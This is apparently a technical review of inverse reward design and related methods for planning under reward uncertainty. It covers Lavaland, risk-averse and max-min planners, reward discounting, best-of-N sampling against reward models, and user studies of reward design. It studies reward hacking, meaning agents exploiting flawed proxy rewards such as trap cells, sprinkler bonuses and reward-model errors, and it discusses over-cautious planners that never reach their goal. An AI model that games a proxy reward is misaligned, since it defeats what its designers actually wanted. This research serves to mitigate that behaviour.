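Only differences between routes carry information about the reward, as the invariance result showed. But the worst-case rule compares totals across candidates, and those totals depend on where each candidate's zero point is set.

Suppose the robot measures every score relative to route C. C scores 0 under all three candidates, while D scores −5 under $w_1$ and $w_3$, which treat lava as harmless, and +5 under $w_2$. The worst case for D is now −5, so the robot takes C and drives into the lava. If it measures scores relative to D instead, D scores 0, C has a worst case of −5, and the robot takes D, even though the map and the posterior are the same. The robot takes whichever route is set to zero, unless the other scores higher under every candidate. Choosing by average score avoids this problem, because moving the zero shifts both routes' averages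 by the same amount.

A feature's zero point is usually an arbitrary result of how someone coded the sensors, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure each candidate reward function's score relative to the score it gives a fixed reference. They tried three references.

One was the robot's initial state, which then has the same value under every candidate. If the robot starts on dirt and scores its route cell by cell, every dirt cell is worth 0 under every candidate, while a lava cell is worth +1 under $w_1$ and $w_3$ and −9 under $w_2$. A robot with very uncertain rewards will tend to stay where it is, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider desirable. With this choice, a long walk over dirt also scores the same as a short one.

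Another reference was the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, $\tilde\phi$. In the worked example these are (4, 0, 0), which have a reward of −4 under all three candidates. Subtracting −4 raises every total by four, so the worst cases become −8 for C and −3 for D, and the robot takes D. With this reference, the robot by default tries to match what it would have done in training.

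The remaining reference compares a route with everything else the robot could do:

$$c_i = \log \int \exp\left(w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)\right) d\xi$$

Subtracting $c_i$ turns a route's score into the log of the probability that a maximum-entropy robot with weights $w_i$ would take it. If C and D are the only routes, the lowest probability is 0.7% for both, under $w_2$ for C and under $w_1$ for D. The robot is indifferent because the wrong choice loses five points either way. It would take D if lava were worth −11 and C if lava were worth −9. This reference therefore makes the robot weigh the length of the detour against the possible harm, which a plain worst case on totals does only by chance.

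In a preliminary comparison, the training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, where the robot could usually find a route much like a training route despite the new terrain. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

### One worst case for the route, or one for each step

The robot can also take the minimum separately at every step:

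$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_{i}\; w_i \cdot \phi(s_t)$$

Taking the worst case at each step is more pessimistic than taking it over the whole route, because a different candidate can set the worst case for each cell. Suppose a map contains lava and swamp, neither of which appeared in training. One sampled candidate gives lava −10 and swamp 0, and another gives lava 0 and swamp −10. A route over one cell of each has a worst case of −10 if the robot applies one candidate to the whole route. If it uses the worst candidate at each step, the worst case is −20, although neither candidate gives the route that total.

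The step-by-step version was nevertheless substantially more robust in the preliminary comparison, and this choice mattered more than the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that sampling is the reason. Suppose the robot draws 20 candidates, each with a 10% chance of penalising lava and an independent 10% chance of penalising swamp. There is a 77% chance that the sample includes penalties for both dangers, but only an 18% chance that at least one candidate penalises both. Without such a candidate, the route-wide rule treats a route through lava and swamp as no worse than a route through lava alone.

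The step-by-step rule is also easier to compute. Once the robot has its sample, each state has one fixed worst-case reward, which an ordinary planner can use. The route-wide minimum doesn't split into rewards for separate states, so it needs a different method, such as linear programming. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) presents an even simpler approach for robots that learn from demonstrations. It picks a single cautious set of weights at the end of training, so the robot avoids terrain of uncertain reward without planning over many rewards while it drives.

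### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method in *Lavaland*, a grid world based on Alice's robot. The robot moves in four directions over four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. A random process generated the maps, making neighbouring cells more likely to share a terrain. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

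There were four conditions. In the *side effects* condition, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava.

The *reward hacking* condition used the pair of terrain sensors that give matching readings in training but different readings on lava, with three features from each. A lava cell might be worth, say, +20 under a candidate reward function that relies on one sensor and −3 under a candidate that relies on the other. The robot plans for the worst case, −3, so it prefers a cell that both sensors read as the target.

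The other two conditions removed the terrain indicators. Each cell gave the robot 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type, and the designer had no category for lava. In the *raw observations* condition, the researchers took 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, and fitted a linear reward on the 50 numbers to the values +1, +0.1 and −0.2. In the *classifier features* condition, they trained a classifier to label each cell as target, dirt or grass and gave the labels the same three values. Examples of three terrains provide little information about many of the 50 weights, so candidate reward functions that match on all the training terrain can still assign different rewards to lava.

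In each condition, one robot maximised the proxy literally. Others used inverse reward design, approximating the normalising constant with either the sampled proxies or the demonstration shortcut, and then planned for the worst case. The researchers measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the side effects and reward hacking conditions, robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than robots that took the given reward literally. The results were essentially the same when the robots used raw observations, so a robot could avoid a terrain that nobody had built a detector for. The paper shows these results in bar charts, without printed rates.

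Classifier features were much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had to give each lava cell some label, and a single lava cell labelled as target is enough to attract the robot. If each lava cell independently had a one-in-ten chance of that label, a map with ten of them would contain at least one false target 65% of the time. Inverse reward design also did worse, because the training behaviour came from planning over the classifier's labels. Those labels are not a linear function of the raw numbers, but the candidate rewards were. The inference had to find a linear reward that reproduced the behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. Finding such a reward is much easier with a linear proxy.

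No condition had a human designer. The researchers chose the proxy uniformly at random in the first two conditions and fixed it themselves in the other two. A random proxy is an odd test of a model in which designers choose proxies for the behaviour they produce. It tests whether the robot can ignore a lava weight that no evidence supports, but not whether the robot can recover what a person wanted. The preliminary comparison used to choose the planner also used the side effects and reward hacking features, so those two conditions were not a fresh test of the planner.

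The measure has a larger problem, since a robot that never leaves its starting cell touches no lava and gets a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report how often the cautious robots reached the target or how much true reward they collected. The Lavaland experiments therefore show that the method prevents a particular accident, but not that it lowers regret.

### Avoiding the gold as well as the lava

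Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, including a giant pot of gold. In the worked example, suppose the third feature counts cells of some new terrain that could be worth −10, 0 or +10. If the terrain turns out to be gold, route C is worth 8 and route D is worth −7. The worst-case robot takes D, for a regret of 15. It can't do better, because it can't learn to tell lava from gold on a training map that contains neither.

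The robot's caution also depends on how many samples it draws. Suppose the weight of the new terrain has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The lowest of 10 samples is about −15 on average, and the lowest of 100 is about −25. Drawing more samples gives the robot a more accurate estimate of its uncertainty and also makes it more cautious.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, measured how much reward a robot gave up by planning cautiously in 12 × 12 grid worlds. The robot updated its posterior as a simulated person compared rewards for it. At each stage, Liampas ran several planners on a fixed set of test environments. One planner maximised expected reward. Two cautious planners used the lowest reward among 10 or 100 samples at each state. Two others used the average reward minus 1 or 100 times its variance across samples.

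The planner that subtracted the variance with a multiplier of 1 had the best combination of low regret and low variance. But while the posterior was still wide, it took safe routes that earned much less true reward. The gap closed when the robot was almost sure of the reward, at about the point where the expected-reward planner also became optimal. The cautious planner's outcomes were more predictable, though. In a further experiment that introduced new features in stages, its variance was almost half that of the expected-reward planner when the robot was most uncertain.

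With stronger settings, the robot tended to stay close to its starting cell. Liampas calls this *blindness to success*, because the robot avoids uncertainty so strongly that it doesn't pursue its goal. A heavy variance penalty can also make the robot prefer a guaranteed harm to an uncertain benefit. With a penalty multiplier of 1, an action that always scores −50 beats one that averages +10 with a variance of 100, because the second scores 10 − 100 = −90 after the penalty.

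Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose reducing over-caution by having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions, and they expect this to be key to the approach. It helps only if someone is available to answer before the robot has to act.

### Degrees of caution

Between the average and the worst case lies a continuous range. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it for language models. Developers train these models against a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's preferences to score answers. Developers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores, so they face the same choice as the robot with its candidates. The combined score is

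$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

where the expectation runs over the possible rewards. One way to read the formula is to imagine an adversary who can make the bad candidates more likely but pays a price, $\tau$, for departing from the posterior. At a very high price the adversary leaves the posterior alone, and the formula gives the average. As the price approaches zero, the adversary puts everything on the worst candidate. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, the same kind of penalty that Liampas used.

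Route D scores −7 under every candidate, so in the worked example only the score of C changes:

| Price $\tau$ | Score of C | Mean minus variance / $2\tau$ | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | −6.38 | −6.38 | C |
| 100 | −6.50 | −6.50 | C |
| 10 | −7.61 | −7.61 | D |
| 1 | −11.17 | −18.69 | D |

The robot switches routes when $\tau$ is about 20. The variance shortcut is accurate when caution is mild, but at $\tau = 1$ it scores C well below −12, the score the most pessimistic candidate gives it. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the shortcut as a default. With five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is 71%, and finer details of the distribution would be even harder to estimate.

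Their analysis is mathematical and has no experiments, but it offers an explanation for earlier findings that taking the minimum prediction of an ensemble of reward models can work less well than taking the average when the ensemble is small or its members make similar mistakes. The minimum discards the other members' predictions, and if all the members share an error, the minimum has that error too.

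The robot still needs a reference point. If the robot measures scores relative to route C, route D averages −0.62 and any amount of caution lowers D's score further, so the robot would take the lava route at every value of $\tau$.

### Training against every plausible proxy

Sampling candidate rewards and planning over them works on small grids. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the worst-case idea to neural-network policies in larger simulations. They start with a proxy and a *reference policy*, an existing policy that is safe but mediocre. They assume that the true reward has correlation $r$ with the proxy over the situations the reference policy visits. Many rewards satisfy that condition, and the algorithm trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

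After scaling every reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the problem reduces to maximising

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]^2}$$

Here $R$ is the proxy, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ measure how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each combination of state and action. The $\chi^2$ term measures how much these frequencies differ. The policy gains from a high proxy score and is penalized for behaving differently from the reference. The subtracted term removes from the penalty the part of the difference that the proxy score accounts for. The penalty disappears when $r = 1$ and dominates as $r$ falls.

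Liu and colleagues compared this max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy but trusts one fixed proxy. They used five simulated tasks with known true rewards:

- *Traffic*, where the proxy scores vehicle speed and the true reward scores commuting time.
- *Pandemic*, where the proxy leaves out political cost.
- *Glucose*, where the proxy scores expected patient cost and the true reward uses a blood-sugar measure.
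- *Tomato*, where the proxy adds a bonus for visiting a sprinkler.
- A language-model task, where a small reward model stands in for a much larger one.

The first three numeric columns show true reward on each task's own scale, and the last two show worst-case reward on the standardised scale. Higher is better in every numeric column.

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
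|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policy has a better worst case than ORPO on every task, often by a very large margin, though some advantage is expected because it trains on that quantity. On true reward, it beat ORPO in Pandemic and Glucose and lost in the other three tasks. That comparison favors ORPO, because its developers tune its correlation setting by checking the true reward, which a real designer couldn't do. The max-min policy also beat the reference policy on all five tasks, whereas ORPO fell below it in Pandemic. A designer worried about doing worse than the reference policy might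 accept the max-min policy's lower true reward in Traffic.

The pot-of-gold problem is more severe here because the correlation doesn't constrain the reward in situations that the reference policy never visits, so the worst case can assign them any reward, however bad. In theory, a max-min policy avoids these situations entirely, and the guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove covers only policies that do. In Tomato, the max-min policy still spent about 0.001% of its time in such situations, compared with 0.025% for ORPO. The reported worst cases exclude these visits.

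Liu and colleagues also worry about over-caution, so they narrow the set of candidate rewards to weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. True reward rose from −750 to −675 in Traffic and from −11.01 to −9.90 in Pandemic, the best result on that task. But this variant did worse when they computed the worst case over the features of the true reward, some of which its training had not included. In Pandemic, the standardised worst case fell from 0.65 to −0.17. Narrowing the candidates helps only if the true reward is still among them, and inverse reward design has the same limitation.

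Inverse reward design derives its uncertainty from the training environment, so it can distinguish terrain the designer had to choose about, such as grass, from terrain the designer didn't, such as lava. The max-min method's uncertainty depends on a single number, $r$, which the engineer has to guess. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to set it and suggest starting with a moderate value, because policies trained with $r$ around 0.3 to 0.4 held up best in Tomato and Traffic.

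### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, shrinks the value of doubtful actions instead of looking for a worst case. The agent scores action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\left(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta_h\,\sigma_h(s,a)\right)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimate from five learned value functions, $\sigma_m$ is how much those estimates disagree, and $\sigma_h$ is how much three simulated human annotators disagree. The multipliers $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta_h$ set the strength of the discount.

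Singha tested the method in grid worlds where reaching the goal earns 10 points, each step loses 0.1, and trap cells give 4 points that are not part of the true reward. In a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard learning agent visited traps 4,289.5 times over the last 100 episodes, while the discounting agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. In ablations on a smaller grid, the baseline agent visited traps 16.2 times, and agents that estimated their uncertainty but didn't act on it visited them 13.5 to 14.8 times. With the full discount, visits fell to about zero.

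There are two reasons to be careful with these results. Singha programmed one of the simulated annotators to give especially erratic scores at the traps, so the uncertainty signal marked the places the agent had to avoid. Real annotators might agree with one another about a misleading reward.

The other concern is whether the agent reached the goal. Its mean reward on the 10 × 10 grid was 1.23, against 165.87 for the standard agent. Singha explains that the low figure is intentional, because the agent forgoes the trap's rewards. But an episode that reaches the goal earns at least 2 points even if it uses all 80 steps, so the agent can't have reached the goal every time. On the 6 × 6 grid, its average true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent gets by wandering for 40 steps without finding the goal or the trap. The observed return on that grid was 9.1, which looks more like success, so it's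 unclear how often the agent reached the goal there. Singha reports that very large values of $\lambda$ discourage exploration and sometimes prevent the agent from reaching the goal efficiently.

Caution has a clearer benefit in a setting where the system can't choose to do nothing. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) studies *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Accuracy tends to rise with N and then fall, because a larger pool contains more odd answers that the reward model scores wrongly. Yu and colleagues train a small network on the language model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so the program subtracts a penalty from its score.

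They generated answers with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained the penalty network only on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

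On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak accuracy over all values of N, from 79.3% with the reward model alone to 82.6% with the combination, as well as preventing a decline. On the other two tests, the program did best when it did not use the reward model and returned the most familiar-looking answer, which is as much evidence that the reward model was weak as that the penalty was strong.

Yu and colleagues argue that an earlier approach, which keeps the overall distribution of chosen answers close to the language model's usual output, is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers equally, including better ones. Their own penalty applies to each answer separately, but it still counts against a good answer that looks unusual. This does less harm than it would for a robot on a map, because the program always has to return something and the familiar answers are often right.

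## Designing a separate reward for each environment

A cautious robot limits the harm an uncertain reward can do, but it gives up some good routes. More evidence from the designer would reduce the uncertainty. Ratner and colleagues collect it by having her design a separate reward for each training environment, which they call *independent* reward design. The usual process, *joint* reward design, uses one reward for all the environments. The separate rewards may contradict each other, so the robot has to infer a common reward from them.

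### Two courtyards and two grass weights

Suppose dirt always has a weight of −1 and the designer only has to choose a weight for grass. In the first courtyard, the robot can take a detour over four cells of dirt or a shortcut over one cell of dirt and two of grass. She wants it to stay off the grass, so she gives grass a weight of −10. In the second courtyard, the shortcut is the same, but the detour is seven cells long. She thinks that is too far and wants the robot to take the shortcut, so she gives grass a weight of −1.

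Each reward works in its own courtyard and fails in the other. With a weight of −10, the robot takes the long detour in the second courtyard, because the shortcut scores −21 and the detour −7. With a weight of −1, it crosses the grass in the first courtyard, because the shortcut scores −3 and the other route −4. Averaging the weights to −5.5 still sends the robot on the long detour in the second courtyard.

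But her two choices are compatible. The detour has the higher reward in the first courtyard when the grass weight is below −1.5, and the shortcut has the higher reward in the second when the weight is above −3. Any weight between −3 and −1.5 gives the behaviour she wanted in both courtyards, though neither weight she wrote is in that range.

The robot can find this out with the designer model from inverse reward design. As before, suppose that half of the available proxies lead to each route, that $\beta = 1$, and that three candidate grass weights start out equally likely.

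| Candidate grass weight | Likelihood of her choice, first courtyard | Likelihood of her choice, second courtyard | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.264 | 0.291 |
| −2 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.644 | 0.709 |
| −10 | almost 1 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | almost 0 |

The posterior mean from both courtyards together is −1.71, which produces the right route in each. The first courtyard alone gives a mean of −5.87, which fails in the second, and the second alone gives −1.47, which narrowly fails in the first.

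### Multiplying the evidence

With $N$ environments, the general rule is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the proxy reward the designer wrote for environment $M_i$ and $w$ is a candidate for the true reward. Multiplying is valid only if each proxy depends on nothing but the true reward and its own environment. Ratner and colleagues call this a reasonable simplification. A person who works through five maps in a row may not fit it very well, since she might start each map from the last one's settings or misunderstand the same weight every time. The same mistake would then count as five separate pieces of evidence, and the robot would be surer than it should be.

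Each factor needs its own normalising constant, which Ratner and colleagues approximate with randomly sampled proxies whose weights all lie between 0 and 1. With five environments and 1,000 sampled proxies, this would take 5,000 planning runs. Their approximation leaves out the extra term for the candidate itself, so with linear rewards and stored features, the robot can evaluate new candidates without planning again.

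The robot then samples candidates with the *Metropolis algorithm*. It starts from any candidate, proposes a random change, and compares the posteriors of the new and old candidates. If the new one is more probable, the robot moves to it. If it is less probable, the robot moves with a probability equal to the new posterior divided by the old one. In the courtyard example, it would accept a move from −2 to −1 about 41% of the time and a move from −2 to −10 about once in 800,000 tries. Over many steps, the share of time it spends at each candidate approaches that candidate's posterior probability.

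Finally, the robot plans with the mean of the sampled weights. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the remaining uncertainty and mention risk-averse planning as another option.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make a case for the mean, though, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They prove that planning with the average of all the rewards that fit a demonstration minimises average regret over those rewards. They consider this a sensible compromise between picking one of those rewards arbitrarily and planning for the worst one, which can be overly conservative and hard to compute.

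The result depends on how the average weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that even treating every reward within fixed bounds as equally likely can favour some behaviours over others. If every grass weight from −10 to 0 were equally likely, then before the designer had written anything, the robot would assign an 85% probability to her wanting the detour in the first courtyard and 70% to her wanting it in the second.

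### Two possible sources of improvement

Independent design differs from the usual process in two ways. The designer works on one environment at a time, and the robot treats her rewards as evidence instead of maximising them as written. If the robot then does better, either change could be responsible.

Ratner and colleagues add a second baseline, *IRD-augmented* joint design. The designer writes one reward for all the environments, but the robot treats it as if she had chosen it separately in each one, infers a posterior over the true reward, and plans with the posterior mean. Comparing this baseline with ordinary joint design shows the benefit of interpreting the reward in context, and comparing it with independent design shows the benefit of splitting the task.

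The likelihood depends on a proxy only through the behaviour it produces, so a designer who found −2 for both courtyards would give the robot exactly the posterior in the table above. More generally, a designer who got the right behaviour in every training environment would give the robot the same posterior under either process. Apart from sampling noise, any remaining advantage of independent design in the second comparison must therefore come from people getting the behaviour right more often when they work on one environment at a time.

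### The two user studies

The first study used a grid world in which the robot could move in eight directions over up to five kinds of terrain. Participants set the reward weights with sliders. The researchers chose five training environments by hand so that each had a different mix of terrain and none contained every kind. In the joint condition, participants worked on all five environments together, and in the independent condition, one at a time. In both conditions, they tried to reproduce the path that a hidden reward produced, and the researchers computed regret on 100 new maps.

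The second study used a simulated Jaco, a robot arm with seven joints, in a room with a table, a vase and a person. Participants set four weights, one each for the distance from the arm's hand to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. After each change they could watch the resulting trajectory. They again tried to match a trajectory produced by a hidden reward.

Participants in both studies were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and each tried both processes. Independent design did better on every measure. The table gives p-values, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the two processes were equally good.

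| | Grid world | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 60 |
| Order of the two processes | Independent always first | Varied to balance the order |
| Time taken | p = 0.04 | p < 0.01 |
| Regret, against ordinary joint design | p < 0.01 | p < 0.0001 |
| Regret, against IRD-augmented joint design | p < 0.001 | p < 0.0001 |
| Rated ease of use | p < 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 |

On average across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time, led to 69.8% less regret in the held-out environments and received ease ratings 84.6% higher. In the grid world, interpreting the joint reward in context lowered its regret, but not to the level of independent design, so part of the improvement came from splitting the task itself.

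A weakness of the grid study is that independent design always came first. Ratner and colleagues chose this order to deal with learning, and suggest that it may have slightly disadvantaged independent design, since participants had more practice by the time they reached the joint task. That seems right for time and regret, unless people got tired. The ratings are harder to interpret, because someone who has just tuned five environments one by one may find it especially frustrating to tune all five together. In the grid world, the average ease rating was 134% higher for independent design (5.49) than for joint design (2.35). If the overall increase of 84.6% is a plain average of the two studies, the increase for the arm was only about 36%. The arm task differed in other ways too, but part of the grid world's larger gap in ratings may come from the order.

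The arm existed only in simulation, so these results don't cover sensor errors or contact with real objects. The participants also weren't robot engineers, though experience may not make the task easy. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), earlier research found that tuning as few as four reward weights, the number in the arm study, is surprisingly difficult. The paper's own study tested a feedback score meant to help 11 reinforcement learning practitioners choose weights.

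Both studies showed participants the target path. This was the most artificial part of the studies, but it kept differences in how people understood the task from affecting the results. Ratner and colleagues planned to study independent design "in the wild" later. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for their own preferred driving style in a simulator, with no target path. But they compared ways of choosing the next environment and did not compare joint design with independent design. They had no true reward from which to compute regret, so they counted violations such as collisions and driving off the track.

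### How many rewards fit an environment

Ratner and colleagues explain the advantage of independent design with the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward that produces the desired trajectory in a given environment:

$$\mathcal{F}_\epsilon(M, \xi) = \{w : d(\xi, \xi^*_w) \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $\xi$ is the desired trajectory, $\xi^*_w$ is the best trajectory under the weights $w$, and $d$ is the distance between them. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for small differences on a robot arm. In the grid world it was zero, so the paths had to match exactly. The literature on demonstrations uses the same idea. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes the feasible set as all the objectives the expert may be optimising.

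In the courtyard example, suppose the grass slider runs from −10 to 0. The feasible set for the first courtyard is everything below −1.5, which is 85% of the slider. For the second courtyard it is everything above −3, or 30%. A joint designer needs a weight in both sets, which leaves 15% of the slider. If people guessed at random, a joint designer would need 6.7 guesses on average, and she might have to check each one in both courtyards. An independent designer would need 1.2 guesses for the first courtyard and 3.3 for the second. People don't guess at random, but the overlap usually shrinks quickly as the number of environments and weights increases.

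A small feasible set makes an environment harder to design for but more informative. If the robot took the desired route through a courtyard only when the grass weight was between −2.1 and −1.9, random guessing would take about 50 attempts, but once the designer succeeded, the robot would know the weight almost exactly. In the first courtyard, she would probably succeed immediately, but the robot would learn only that the weight was below −1.5.

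To test this, the researchers measured feasible sets in the grid world and chose groups of five environments that varied in whether the individual sets and their overlap were large or small. Each of the four groups had 20 participants. With independent design, people took less time on environments with larger feasible sets (p < 0.0001). A separate test gave only weak support to the prediction that joint design would be faster when the overlap was larger (p = 0.11).

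Regret, by contrast, was highest when the feasible sets and their overlap were both large, and lowest when both were small. Independent design still had lower regret than joint design on average. The advantage was clear when the individual sets were large, but smaller and not statistically significant when they were small. Independent design therefore helps most when each environment is easy on its own but a single reward that works everywhere is hard to find.

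Each combination of sizes had only one group of environments, picked at random from those that qualified. As a result, any other peculiarity of a group, such as an unusually confusing map, would look like an effect of its feasible sets.

### Where the advantage disappears

Another experiment varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each environment, from two to all five, again with 20 participants per setting. Ratner and colleagues correctly predicted that independent and joint design would perform about equally at both extremes. With two terrains, only one trade-off matters, so the task is easy either way. With all five, an independent designer has to consider every weight in every environment, just as a joint designer does.

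Independent design did better with three or four terrains, but the evidence for this is stronger in participants' ratings of ease of use than in time or regret. The difference in ratings remained significant after correcting for 28 comparisons. The differences in time and regret did not, and were significant only in direct comparisons planned in advance.

The last experiment used three, five, seven or nine environments, with 20 participants for each number. Independent design led to lower regret and received better ratings at every number, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five environments. With three, there were few environments to consider at once, and with seven or nine, the independent designer also had many separate rewards to write.

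The two main studies tested independent design under favourable conditions. The grid study used five environments, the only number at which the time saving was significant, and each environment contained only some of the terrains. In the sensitivity studies, independent design reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6% on average, compared with 51.4% and 69.8% in the main studies. The abstract in the conference proceedings says that independent design "compares favorably" with joint design, while another copy of the paper by Ratner and colleagues says it "outperforms" joint design. "Compares favorably" fits these results better. Participants in the sensitivity studies also always used independent design before joint design, so the doubt about the ratings in the first grid study applies to these studies too.

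Ratner and colleagues note that many robotics projects have very large training sets, with far more than nine environments. They leave open how to choose a moderate number of environments that would still teach the robot most of what it needs.

### When no single reward fits

Every target path in the studies came from one hidden reward, so a reward that fitted all the environments always existed. A real designer's wishes might not be so consistent. Suppose the first courtyard has artificial turf, which she doesn't mind the robot crossing, and the second has a newly seeded lawn. She wants the shortcut in the first courtyard and the long detour in the second. If the robot's only feature is "grass", no single weight on that feature can produce both paths, because the shortcut requires a weight above −1.5 and the detour requires one below −3.

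The same calculation on these reversed choices gives exactly the same posterior as before, 71% on −2 and 29% on −1. The mean is again −1.71, which now produces the wrong route in both courtyards. The only sign of a problem is that every product of likelihoods is about 20 times smaller than in the original table, and normalising the products to add up to one removes this difference.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, consider two sources that conflict because the model of at least one is wrong. Every candidate reward then has a very low likelihood under one source or the other, and they warn that normalising the result will probably produce "garbage". They argue that the robot should become less certain when this happens.

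Averaging two conflicting rewards can also produce behaviour that neither would produce alone. Suppose one reward counts only cake, the other counts only toast, and the robot can serve one of three meals. The first has a whole cake and a salad, the second has a whole slice of toast and a salad, and the third has 0.6 of a cake and 0.6 of a slice of toast but no salad. The first meal scores highest under the cake reward and the second under the toast reward, so optimising either reward leads to a salad. Under the average, the first two meals score 0.5 and the third scores 0.6, so the robot serves no salad. Krasheninnikov and colleagues construct an abstract case with this structure. Ratner and colleagues average over the posterior and not over the rewards as written, but planning with the mean carries the same risk when the posterior is split between very different rewards.

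Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead propose combining the two rewards through the behaviour they produce. A program simulates runs of an agent that maximises the first reward and an agent that maximises the second, mixes them in random proportions, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward that fits the mixture. Repeating this gives a range of rewards. Following any of them scores at least as well under the true reward as following the worse of the two original rewards.

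That guarantee also restricts the method to behaviour somewhere between the two originals. In one simulated kitchen, flour could be made into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. The agent was set up to avoid steps that closed off options. With the proposed method it made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. This is right if one of the strong preferences is correct, but not if both are errors. A variant that also considered mixtures of the individual weights left the flour unused. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that no method can both keep the guarantee and allow for errors in both rewards, and their experiments had no human designers.

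A designer can also avoid contradictions by answering questions instead of writing rewards. The program in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* constructs each new question to divide the region of weights that the earlier answers allow. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights in the reward. Either answer leaves some possible weights, so the answers can never contradict each other. But a mistaken answer permanently removes the true reward from the region, and no later answer can reveal the mistake because every later question only divides what is left.

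## Choosing the next question or environment to put to the designer

In the methods so far, the designer mostly decides what evidence the robot gets by picking the environments and writing the rewards. But the posterior shows what the robot is still unsure about, so a program can use it to choose what to show her next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key to inverse reward design, and two later methods supply them. In *active inverse reward design*, from Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, the robot stays in one training environment and asks the designer to choose among a few rewards. In *assisted reward design*, from He and Dragan, the robot proposes a new environment and she writes a reward for it.

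### What the best flight hides

Mindermann and colleagues explain their method with a program that buys plane tickets for Alice. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first gives price a weight of −1, and the program picks a $6 flight over the $7 flight she prefers. She sees that the $7 flight is nonstop and adds a weight of −5 for stops, and the program then picks that flight. She gives overnight flights no weight because the program never wrongly picked one. Its next purchase is a cheap overnight ticket that she doesn't want.

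These three flights fit the story:

| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Reward as Alice wrote it | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | −11 | −14 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | −7 | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | −13 | −13 |

With inverse reward design, the program would learn from this that the $7 flight is the best of the three. Call the penalty for a stop $s$ and the penalty for an overnight flight $n$, both in dollars. The $7 flight beats the $6 one only if $s$ is at least 1, and beats the $8 one only if $n$ is at most $s + 1$. So even if the program knew that $s$ was 5, $n$ could be anything from 0 to 6. Suppose the next search offers two nonstop flights, one overnight for $6 and one by day for $8. The right choice depends on whether $n$ is more than 2, which the program can't tell from what it has learned.

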